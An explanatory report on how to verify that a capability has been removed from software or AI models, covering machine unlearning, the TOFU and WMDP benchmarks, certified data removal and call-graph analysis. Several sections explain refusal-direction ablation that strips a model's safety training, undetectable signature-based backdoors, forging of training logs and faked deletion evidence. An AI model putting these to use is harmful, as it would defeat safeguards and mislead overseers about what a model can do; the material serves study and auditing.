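# How to verify that a capability has been removed and not just hidden or moved

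## What a claim of removal says, and four ways capabilities are removed

Software and AI developers sometimes announce that a system can no longer do something it used to do. A company might say it has deleted a feature from a program, a laboratory that it has removed a language model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus, or a security team that it has cleaned an image classifier an attacker had tampered with. To verify such a claim, someone must show that the ability is absent from the system and has not just stopped appearing where people usually look for it. Removing abilities from trained models is largely the work of *machine unlearning*, a branch of machine learning that changes a model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The usual evidence of removal is a test that the system used to pass and now fails.

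In a hypothetical case, a company's language model correctly answers 70% of a set of four-option questions on dangerous virology. After an unlearning procedure, it scores 25% on the same questions, the rate expected from blind guessing, and the company reports that the knowledge is gone. Such a test settles little, because four quite different situations could produce that score.

*Removal* means that the capability is absent from the system, so that restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a comparable system that never had it. A *capability* is a task, or class of tasks, that a system can complete at a stated success rate. The definition includes a rate because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so results vary between tries. A model that writes a correct laboratory protocol once in a thousand tries has the capability at a 0.1% success rate but not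 at 70%. A 0.1% rate may be enough for a patient attacker who can recognise a correct answer.

The knowledge may instead remain in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though the usual request no longer brings it out. This is called *suppression*. A different phrasing or a little more training might restore the old answers.

*Relocation* means that the same result is still available through another route or component. Suppose the company sells its model inside an assistant with a search tool, and the tool's index holds the virology papers. Testers who query the model alone see a score of 25%, but a customer using the assistant still gets the old answers. An older copy of the model on a backup server would also give the customer those answers.

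Finally, the procedure may have damaged the model as a whole. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe a "catastrophic collapse" in which a model's general usefulness falls to zero during unlearning and its output turns to gibberish. Such a model scores 25% on virology because it now scores that on every subject. Testing it on unrelated subjects reveals the damage, which is why unlearning papers routinely report such a test. Even then, the virology capability may not have been removed, since some repair training might restore it along with the model's general ability.

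### Why a capability that returns may never have been there

Critics of a removal claim can make the opposite mistake and assume, whenever the capability reappears, that it was only suppressed. If a critic pastes a virology review into the prompt and the model then answers correctly, the model has used the review. This is *reacquisition*, in which the system learns the capability anew from outside information. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has perfectly forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and large size. If a user defines a tiger in those terms, the model can reason about tigers. A model that had never encountered the concept would do the same, so the result doesn't show whether any of the original knowledge remained. Reacquisition is still a safety problem, and the paper concludes that developers will need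 to filter content however well their unlearning works.

A more informative measure is *recovery cost*, the data, computation or money needed to bring a capability back to its former level. A *relearning test* estimates it by briefly fine-tuning the changed model (training it further on a small, chosen dataset) to see how fast the capability returns. The result means little without the same test on a *never-exposed model*, one trained without the material in question. If the company's model needs 50 documents to get back to 70% and the never-exposed model needs 5,000 to reach that level, some of the virology knowledge had remained. If both need about 5,000, the company's model learned virology from scratch.

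Whether a capability counts as removed therefore depends on what a checker is allowed to try. An *access path* is a sequence of permitted steps that may end in the capability. These steps can include prompting, sampling many answers, editing the model's internal activations, fine-tuning, and calling a tool. A *reachability audit* checks whether any access path within a stated budget leads to the capability. Without a limit on the budget, every model would fail the audit, because anyone with enough money can train a capability such as virology into a model that never had it.

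### Deleting data and deleting a capability

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for a narrower claim than most papers make. Let D be the training data, F the *forget set*, which is the material the model should lose, and D∖F the *retain set*, which is the material it should keep. Exact unlearning means that the procedure yields the same distribution of models as training from scratch on D∖F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance and two runs rarely end in the same parameters. Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ by at most a tolerance τ, using a distance measure that the researcher has to name.

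This is a promise about data, and a developer can keep it without removing any capability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone number. Even if a developer deletes every training document that contains the number and retrains, the new model may still produce it from what it has learned about other phone numbers. A model can also keep broader skills that it learned from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's system. If the company later blocks answers to those particular problems, the model keeps the broader mathematical skill they helped to build. A claim about a capability therefore requires comparison with a model trained without any of the documents that could have taught it the task, including those that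 nobody thought to put in the forget set. Deciding which documents those are is often a matter of judgement.

Other researchers judge removal by what remains inside the network. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers, calls a forgotten class deleted only when the representations specific to it are absent from every layer. If they survive in a middle layer and only the output masks them, the paper calls this suppression. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) distinguishes more finely between a small output, a readout that an outsider can recover and a weakened internal contribution. These distinctions matter for diagnosis, but a leftover trace counts against a claim of removal only to the extent that it makes the capability easier to recover, and some traces may not.

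### The four operations

Deleting code is the easiest kind of removal to picture. A programmer erases a function and the lines that call it, and can then show exactly which text was deleted. This isn't possible with a trained model because, as Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can cleanly locate a contained piece of information in the parameters and cut it out. Even after code is deleted, though, the program may still be able to do the same thing. A second function may do the same job under another name, a plug-in may load the old one at run time, or a previous version may still be on the machine. Program analysis is used to check whether any chain of calls still leads to the deleted behaviour.

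Unlearning in a language model usually means fine-tuning the model on two goals at once. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general form as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss. A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and λ sets how much weight the retain loss gets. Three ways of building the forget loss recur in the literature.

- *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards: it adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Nothing tells it when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse into gibberish to this.
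- *Negative preference optimisation (NPO)* puts a brake on gradient ascent. If ρ is the probability that the model now gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave originally, NPO multiplies the push from that answer by 2ρ^β/(1+ρ^β), where β is a setting; with β = 1 the factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely.
- *Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)* works on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally between input and output. It drives the activations for forget-set text at a chosen layer towards one fixed random vector, and holds those for retain-set text near their original values.

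*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) explains the effect of RMU with a fictional author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If all text about the author ends up at the same vector, the later layers cannot distinguish a question about the father from one about the mother, so the model has to answer both the same way.

Researchers disagree about what these algorithms attempt to do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats gradient ascent as the typical method for attempting removal. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, since both act on the probability of particular answers, and RMU as obfuscation. The second classification describes the mathematics better. None of the three loss functions contains a term for how hard the capability is to recover, so if recovery turns out to be hard, that is a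 by-product that has to be measured separately.

*Directional ablation* removes a single direction from a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it on chat models whose developers had trained them to decline harmful requests. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at many places in the network and kept the most effective candidate. The result is the *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations that strongly influences whether the model declines a request. Scaled to length 1, it becomes a unit vector r, and the ablation replaces every activation x by

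x' = x − r(r·x).

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component. In two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r·x = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Now take x = (5, 5). Here r·x = 7, and x' is again (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along r, so after the ablation later layers receive the same input from both. The formula leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every position in the text. They also show that a one-time edit of the model's weight matrices has the same effect, so anyone can save and share the altered model as an ordinary file.

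Refusal ablation differs from the other three methods because it removes a safeguard. The behaviour that may resurface is refusal, and the person who wants it to stay removed wants harmful requests answered. *Attack success rate* is normally the share of attempts that bring out the behaviour a developer meant to remove, so a low rate supports a removal claim. In work on refusal, the "attack" is the ablation itself, so a high rate means that the ablation worked. If subtracting one direction is enough to make a model give detailed harmful answers, then its safety training had suppressed the dangerous knowledge behind those answers without removing it.

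The last operation is removing *backdoors*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, and its *trigger* is the input that sets it off. For example, a classifier might read every road sign correctly unless the sign has a small yellow sticker on it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains why further training on clean examples can fail to remove a backdoor. Ordinary training changes only the weights of neurons (a network's elementary units) that at least one training input activates, and the backdoor's neurons can stay inactive on clean inputs. The fine-pruning defence therefore first prunes, or switches off, the neurons that are inactive on clean data, then trains the remaining network on clean examples to restore the accuracy lost to pruning. The evaluation measures accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate with the trigger present.

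### TOFU and WMDP

Two benchmarks dominate the evaluation of unlearning in language models. One is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters know exactly where the model learned about them. They can also produce a never-exposed model with little compute by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on only the retained authors.

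TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with the one never exposed to the forgotten authors. For each question about those authors, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability a model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with a correction for length. A model that gives the wrong answers 0.1 on average and the right one 0.4 has a ratio of 0.25, which suggests that it knows the answer. A model that doesn't know should have a ratio nearer to 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the two models' ratios. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. A value below 0.05 means that the models are distinguishable, and a high value counts as good forgetting. A separate utility score covers the retained authors,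 real authors and general facts.

TOFU's great strength is its comparison with a never-exposed model, which penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. Its reliance on a p-value is weaker, because a test can miss a real difference, particularly in a small sample. With 2 forgotten authors (40 questions), the two models' distributions must be about 0.30 apart before p drops below 0.05, while with 20 authors a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same imperfect unlearning could therefore pass on the small forget set and fail on the large one. Even a perfect score reflects only how the models answer these questions today and doesn't measure how hard the removed knowledge would be to recover.

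Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset. To avoid publishing a manual, the question writers chose knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it. Researchers look for accuracy near 25% on WMDP together with a nearly unchanged score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Shkabrii and colleagues still take 25% as their target, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports the two accuracies side by side.

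Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge that a malicious user would need. The invented company relied on the same inference, which the scoring method weakens further. The evaluator checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely, so the model never writes an answer, and Fan and colleagues argue that such scores often overstate the success of removal. A model that was never exposed to the hazardous material might also score above 25%, because sound general biology could help it eliminate some wrong options. In that case, a developer who insists on 25% has removed more than the hazardous material. A score far below 25% would point to retained knowledge, because a model can hardly avoid the right answer that reliably without being able to identify it.

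| Operation | What is removed | Customary test | What that test leaves unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting code | A function or module, and the calls to it | The old request fails and the rest of the program still works | Duplicates, plug-ins and old versions that give the same result |
| Unlearning (gradient ascent, NPO, RMU) | Knowledge contained in or represented by the forget set | WMDP accuracy near 25% with MMLU steady; on TOFU, high forget quality with steady utility | Other phrasings, written answers, recovery cost, and tools that supply the same knowledge |
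| Directional ablation of refusal | One direction in the activations, and with it a safeguard | Few replies to harmful requests contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" | Whether the replies are coherent and competent, and whether refusal returns by another route or after further training |
| Backdoor removal by further training or pruning | The response to a planted trigger | Low attack success rate with the known trigger, high accuracy on clean inputs | Variant or unknown triggers, and how little training revives the backdoor |

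## What can be proved about the absence of a capability

The usual tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to make. A proof could cover every input and every sequence of steps, so a claim of removal would ideally rest on one. Whether such a proof is possible depends largely on what the checker knows. Most of the theorems that rule out a proof concern a checker who has only the finished system to judge. The theorems that show a proof is possible rely on how the system was built or restricted.

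### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem applies to what a program does rather than to its text. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether some input would make it send out the customer list.

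The proof shows that a checker that could always recognise programs that leak the customer list would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing had proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program and input. For any program a and input i, we can write a new program that silently runs a on i and then sends out the customer list. The new program leaks the list if and only if a stops on i, so we could use the checker to determine whether a stops.

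This rules out any single method that works for all programs. Someone may still prove that a particular program never leaks the list, and an analyst can build a checker that reports a possible leak whenever it cannot exclude one. Such a checker will raise false alarms, but its "no leak" verdicts are reliable. Some analyses based on call graphs (maps of which functions call which) are designed to err only by raising false alarms.

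Rice's theorem is also less of an obstacle for a language model on its own than for ordinary software. A model computes each next word in a fixed number of operations, so the computation always stops, and in theory a checker could try every prompt up to some length. In practice there are far too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 pieces. If the model can write and run programs with memory that can grow, Rice's theorem applies to the combined system.

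### Whether an access right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a user with no right to read a file could gain that right through some sequence of permitted commands. This problem resembles relocation.

Their model is a table with a row for each *subject* (a user or running process) and a column for each *object* (a file, or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a few primitive operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. Trusted subjects could always give the right to others, so whoever checks for safety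 should first delete them from the table.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting table. They made the table simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is there, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict in general whether a machine will do so. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can judge every starting table.

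Restricting a system can make safety decidable, but not always practical to check. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but complete for polynomial space, so answering it probably takes exponential time. Safety is also decidable for real computers because their memory is finite, but a method that takes longer than anyone can wait is of little use to an auditor. If every command performs just one primitive operation, safety is again decidable, because the shortest leaking sequence has a bounded length and a program can try every sequence up to that length. "Protection in Operating Systems", which proves this result, describes such systems as "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file in its model of UNIX takes two operations, one to create the file and another to record its owner.

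They also point out that anyone who finds a leak in these one-operation systems can prove it with a short list of commands. But they think there is probably no proof system that guarantees short proofs of safety, and this difference matters for any audit.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later identified a mistake in the proof for the one-operation case. The proof ignored deletions because it assumed that deleting a right can never help cause a leak. Under the original paper's definition it can, because a right that is deleted and then entered again counts as leaked. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the main undecidability theorem was unaffected. They also proposed a more natural definition, which counts a leak only if the right appears in a cell where it was absent at the start, and found that safety is undecidable under that definition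 too. Even a formal proof of absence needs a careful definition of what is supposed to be absent.

### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* was a response to this negative result. Instead of allowing any set of commands, it fixes four rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, represents the system as a graph whose arrows carry rights:

- *Take*: if A has the take right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
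- *Grant*: if A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- *Create*: a subject can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- *Remove*: a subject can give up rights that it has over something else.

Suppose that A can read an archive and has the take right over B, while B has no rights. Under these rules, B can still gain the right to read the archive in four permitted steps, even though A's take right appears to let rights flow only from B to A. First, B creates a mailbox and keeps the take and grant rights over it. A then takes the grant right over the mailbox from B and uses it to grant the mailbox the right to read the archive. Finally, B takes that right from the mailbox.

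Snyder's theorem makes it unnecessary to search for such sequences. If the graph contains only subjects, B can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in either direction, connects B to a subject that has it. If the chain includes passive objects such as files, the theorem adds conditions on how the arrows run through them. A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new objects without limit.

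A proof covers only what its abstract model of the system represents. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" and reserves "secure" for a concrete system that also implements the model correctly. Bishop also notes that information can move even when no access right does. If A can read B's files and B can read the archive, B can copy the archive's contents into a file that A reads. A then learns what is in the archive without ever acquiring a right to it. Bishop therefore adds a second set of rules to track the flow of information. A developer who has revoked an AI assistant's access to a database would need to analyze both rights and information flow, because another program with access could pass the contents to the assistant.

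Harrison and colleagues thought their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases. To prove that a capability has been removed, a developer may therefore need to build the system in a restricted form from the beginning. If an assistant has a fixed list of tools and its permissions follow rules like Snyder's, an auditor can compute which rights it could ever obtain. If it can install new tools and rewrite its own permissions, there may be no general method for computing this. The restriction makes a system less flexible, which developers of general-purpose agents may not accept.

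### Certified removal of training data

For trained models, the simplest way to prove removal is to retrain from scratch on the retain set. The new model was never trained on the removed data, so it comes from the same distribution as any other model trained without it. But retraining takes a lot of compute. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that takes less. The developer splits the data into portions, trains a network on each and combines their answers, so deleting an example requires retraining only one network. Even this can take too much compute.

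Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the standard of exact removal but keep a guarantee. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, x the example to remove and M the removal procedure. M provides ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

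The numerator is the probability that training followed by removal produces a model in T. The denominator is the same probability for training without x. With ε = 0 the two are equal, as they are after retraining. With ε = 0.1 their ratio lies between about 0.90 and 1.11, and with ε = 1 between about 0.37 and 2.72. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model once contained x. Examining the model can raise that probability to at most 73% with ε = 1, and to at most about 52% with ε = 0.1.

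Because T can be any set of models, the inequality also limits the results of a relearning test. For example, T could be the set of models that reach the old score on the virology questions after fine-tuning on 50 documents. If 1% of never-exposed models do this, then at ε = 1 no more than 2.7% of the cleaned models can. The inequality also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing could not establish.

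Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear models with a *convex* loss, one shaped like a bowl, plus a penalty on large weights that ensures a single lowest point. Removing an example changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. The procedure uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the new lowest point and jumps there in one step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* denotes the old weights, Δ is the removed example's contribution to the slope, and H is the matrix of curvatures for the remaining data. The jump reaches the new minimum exactly for least-squares regression but misses slightly for other losses, and the remaining error could reveal something about x. The developer therefore adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training, large enough to mask that error.

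The noise is necessary because weights can be very close to those of a model that never saw an example and still reveal that the example was in the training data. The paper's example is a regression in which each training example has its own weight, which is exactly zero if the example was absent. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight to a tiny value leaves the model almost identical to a retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight isn't zero knows the example was used in training.

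In an experiment on classifying photographs of scenes, with ε = 1, the method supported more than 10,000 removals before retraining became necessary. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the time needed to retrain. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. However, the certificate applied only to the final linear layer. The features feeding that layer came from a large network trained on a billion public Instagram images, and the procedure did not change that network or remove anything it had learned.

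Deep networks as a whole are much harder to certify. Their loss surface has many valleys, and a training example may have helped move the model into one it would never have reached otherwise. A correction based on the local slope and curvature can't undo that. The size of the matrix H is another obstacle, since it would have 10^18 entries for a model with a billion parameters. Large forget sets add to the difficulty because the error bound for removing a batch at once grows with the square of the batch's size.

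Researchers have since developed certified methods that don't require convexity. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites examples from 2025 for neural networks and for nonconvex functions. In one, *Rewind-to-Delete*, the developer returns to a checkpoint saved during training, continues training on the retained data alone, and adds noise to the result. Going back further reduces the noise required but increases the computation. Such methods weaken the objection that certificates exist only for simple models, but they still certify only the removal of specified data.

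### Why the weights cannot prove their own history

A certificate is also valid only if the developer ran the certified procedure. Thudi and colleagues showed that an outsider cannot confirm this from the weights. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, and each step uses the average of the *gradients* (suggested changes to the parameters) from a small batch of examples. Different batches can have the same average. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one step used two examples with gradients 2 and 6, which average 4. A user then asks the developer to forget the example with gradient 6. If the developer has two other examples with gradients 3 and 5, a batch of those two would have produced the same step.

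The developer can make such a substitution wherever the unwanted example occurs, producing a training log that omits the example and still ends in the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They prove that suitable substitutes exist for ordinary batch training under realistic assumptions about the data, and they demonstrate forging on standard models and datasets. The match only needs to be approximate, because a checker has to tolerate the small differences that arise between hardware.

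The same weights can arise with or without a data point, so the weights alone don't show whether the developer used it. A training log doesn't prove this either, because the developer has the genuine log and could fake one by altering only a few entries. Thudi and colleagues conclude that developers can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm they used, and that an outsider must be able to check that they ran it. The same is true of claims about certified removal.

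The argument that logs can be forged damages claims about a model's history more than claims about its capabilities. Forging a log doesn't change the weights. A model that answered 70% of the virology questions before the forgery will still answer 70% afterwards, and a test will show this whatever the log contains.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) offers a partial solution. It also treats definitions based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit, and replaces the comparison with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test. Under its theorem, a model that meets this condition and remains sufficiently useful also satisfies approximate unlearning as defined by comparison with a retrained model. But the criteria are defined in terms of outputs, and two models with similar outputs can respond quite differently to further training.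 A guarantee about how much further training it would take to restore the capability would need a separate argument.

Evidence that the developer computes is weaker still. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) measures deletion by how much less probable the forget-set answers have become since unlearning. If an unlearning method leaves too small a difference, the model is trained further to increase it. At deployment, the original model drafts the answers, and a filter uses the same measure to reject drafts associated with the forget set. The provider can then show a user excellent evidence of deletion while the original weights remain in service and the knowledge is, in this report's terms, suppressed.

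### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Backdoors are a harder problem, because the person who trained the model may have designed it to pass inspection. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can be done, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a backdoor built from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The attacker can hide the signature in tiny changes to the input,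 such as the last digits of pixel values. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so no feasible number of queries will expose the backdoor.

An inspector who can read the network's parameters might notice the signature checker, so the paper gives another construction that stays hidden from an inspector who can see both the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple model that transforms its input with randomly chosen frequencies and then trains a linear layer on the result. The attacker draws the frequencies from a subtly altered distribution that conceals a secret direction. Telling these frequencies apart from ordinary random ones would require solving *continuous learning with errors*, a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A similar result in the paper, for networks with one hidden layer, assumes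 that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern in noisy data.

These theorems are conditional because they assume the underlying problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The constructions that withstand full inspection cover only simple architectures and require a malicious trainer. The theorems do mean that passing every feasible test can't, in general, establish that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor, though they don't imply that an ordinary attempt to remove a backdoor from a large language model will fail.

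A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved this for certain tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of a string of bits, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any string r. To classify a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs is random on its own, so a trigger hidden in x doesn't change the chance that the model errs on either one. If the model errs on 1% of all inputs, the combined answer is correct at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over five independent choices of r reduces the error to less than one in ten thousand.

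The defence works only because the defender knows something about the structure of the correct answers. The paper proves that versions of it work for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for functions dominated by a few simple periodic patterns. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for answering questions in English. In the linear and polynomial cases, the defence cleans the answer to each query but doesn't change the model, so an attacker who reaches the model directly can still use the backdoor. For the periodic functions, the defender uses queries to build a new model without the backdoor.

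### From data to capabilities

A model can keep a capability even with a perfect certificate that the training data has been removed. Similarly, a model retrained after the developer has deleted every document containing a phone number may still produce that number. Yoon and colleagues accept that, under the definition of unlearning, a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer a question if the retained data contain the relevant information. That may be acceptable to a user who wants a document deleted, but it is a failure for a laboratory that wants its model to be unable to design a virus.

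Conversely, a model may retain some influence from the forget set, perhaps a habit of phrasing picked up from virology papers, without being able to do any virology task. It would fail a strict test of data removal even though the dangerous capability was absent.

A data certificate supports the claim that a capability is absent only if a model trained on the retained data would lack that capability. None of these theorems proves that it would. The answer depends on what a model can infer from the retained data, which researchers have to find out by experiment, for example by training models on filtered data.

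## Program analysis and tests of deleted code

An auditor of ordinary software can read the program. Its functions have names, and most calls between them appear in the text. No algorithm can settle every case, but the auditor can check a particular program for a chain of calls from an entry point to the code that the developer meant to disable.

### Following the calls

*Entry points* are the places where execution can start, such as the function that runs at launch and functions that respond to clicks, network messages or timers. A *call graph* has a node for each function and an arrow from it to every function it may call. To find out which functions are reachable, an analysis tool starts with a set containing the entry points, adds every function they call, and repeats this step until the set stops growing. Any function still outside the set is unreachable.

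Suppose a company wants to remove its sales program's ability to export the customer list. The program has six functions, and `main` is the only entry point.

| Function | What it does | What it calls |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | Starts the program | `showMenu`, `runJobs` |
| `showMenu` | Displays the menu | `clickExport` |
| `clickExport` | Responds to the "Export" menu item | `exportList` |
| `exportList` | Writes the customer list to a file | Nothing |
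| `runJobs` | Runs the night's scheduled jobs | The `run` function of each job |
| `Backup.run` | Makes the nightly backup | `exportList` |

The developer deletes the menu item and `clickExport`. A tester tries everything left in the menu and finds no way to export the customer list. But `exportList` is still in the program, and `Backup.run` calls it every night, so anyone who can open the backup folder can read the list.

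The call graph shows this only if the tool draws the right arrow for one line in `runJobs`, which calls `run` on the next job in a list. The program selects the version of `run` while it is running, based on the kind of job. This is called *dynamic dispatch*. If the tool draws no arrow for that line, the set contains only `main`, `showMenu` and `runJobs`, and `exportList` wrongly appears unreachable. A more cautious tool draws an arrow to every `run` function in the program, which adds `Backup.run` and then `exportList` to the set. If the company never schedules backups, this result is a false alarm because the program never takes that path.

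*Static analysis* examines code without running it. It can consider every path at once, but it raises false alarms. Testing is a form of *dynamic analysis*, which records what happens when the program runs. Every call it records is real, but it provides no evidence about paths that nobody ran, such as the nightly job, which a tester can't trigger by clicking through the sales program.

### When static analysis covers every path

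A static analysis is *sound* if its graph includes every call that could happen in any run. For a call graph, this requires four things:

- The tool has all the code, including libraries and any plug-ins that the program loads later.
- The list of entry points is complete.
- Wherever the target of a call is uncertain, the tool includes every possible target.
- The program cannot create new code while it runs, or the tool assumes that such code could call anything.

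Few real programs and tools meet all four conditions. Many programs use *reflection*, which means looking up a class or function by a name held as data. If a tool assumed that every such lookup might lead anywhere, the graph would contain too many false paths to be of much use, so developers of analysis tools usually leave out some of these calls on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto on static analysis, could name no realistic whole-program analysis tool without such omissions. Published proofs of soundness typically avoid the problem by covering only a restricted version of the programming language. According to *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, excluding reflection alone rules out about 80% of a collection of 461 Java programs.

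Researchers can estimate how much a static call graph misses by running the program and looking for calls that the graph lacks. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) did this for real Java programs and reported a median recall of 0.884, so the graphs typically captured about 88% of the behaviour recorded in test runs.

The gaps were much larger in phone apps. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 static tools on 1,000 Android apps and then gave each app five minutes of random input. On average, the tools' graphs lacked 61% of the functions that ran. Tools that produced fewer false paths tended to miss more real ones. Missing entry points were a major cause of the gaps. For example, an app may ask Android to start a background task, and Android then calls a function that nothing in the app's own code calls.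 Testing was also incomplete, since the random input ran only 8% of an app's functions on average. It still exposed the gaps in the static graphs, which is a good reason to use both methods.

An analyst may not know that a call graph is missing calls. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) compared recorded runs with the call graphs from three widely used Java tools and found 1,459 missing calls. In one example, a program stores the name of a class in a variable before looking the class up, which makes one of the tools, OPAL, miss the call without giving a warning. The researchers used an AI agent to trace the causes of missing calls and add warnings to the tools. In programs held back from this process, the warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missing calls. A coding agent then rewrote programs to avoid the patterns that caused missing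 calls, and succeeded in 30 of 47 cases. A developer who wants to prove that a feature is unreachable may also have to write the program in a style that the tool can analyse.

### How well debloating tools remove features

*Debloating* tools remove code that a particular user doesn't need, to make a program smaller or to leave less code for attackers to exploit. Evaluations of these tools therefore show how often automated deletion removes what it should.

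In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs, from simple file utilities to web servers, using 12 measures of performance, security and correctness. They had developed two of the tools, and the US Navy's research office funded the work. Eight of the tools remove features that only some users want, and the researchers specified which features these tools should keep. The other two remove only library code that the program never calls.

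The overall success rate was 42.5%, but "success" meant only that the stripped program could complete a performance test of the features it should have kept. The rate was 22% for the ten more complex programs. Both figures exclude five programs that a tool called CHISEL had returned unchanged. An unchanged program will normally pass a test of retained features, so passing doesn't show that anything was removed.

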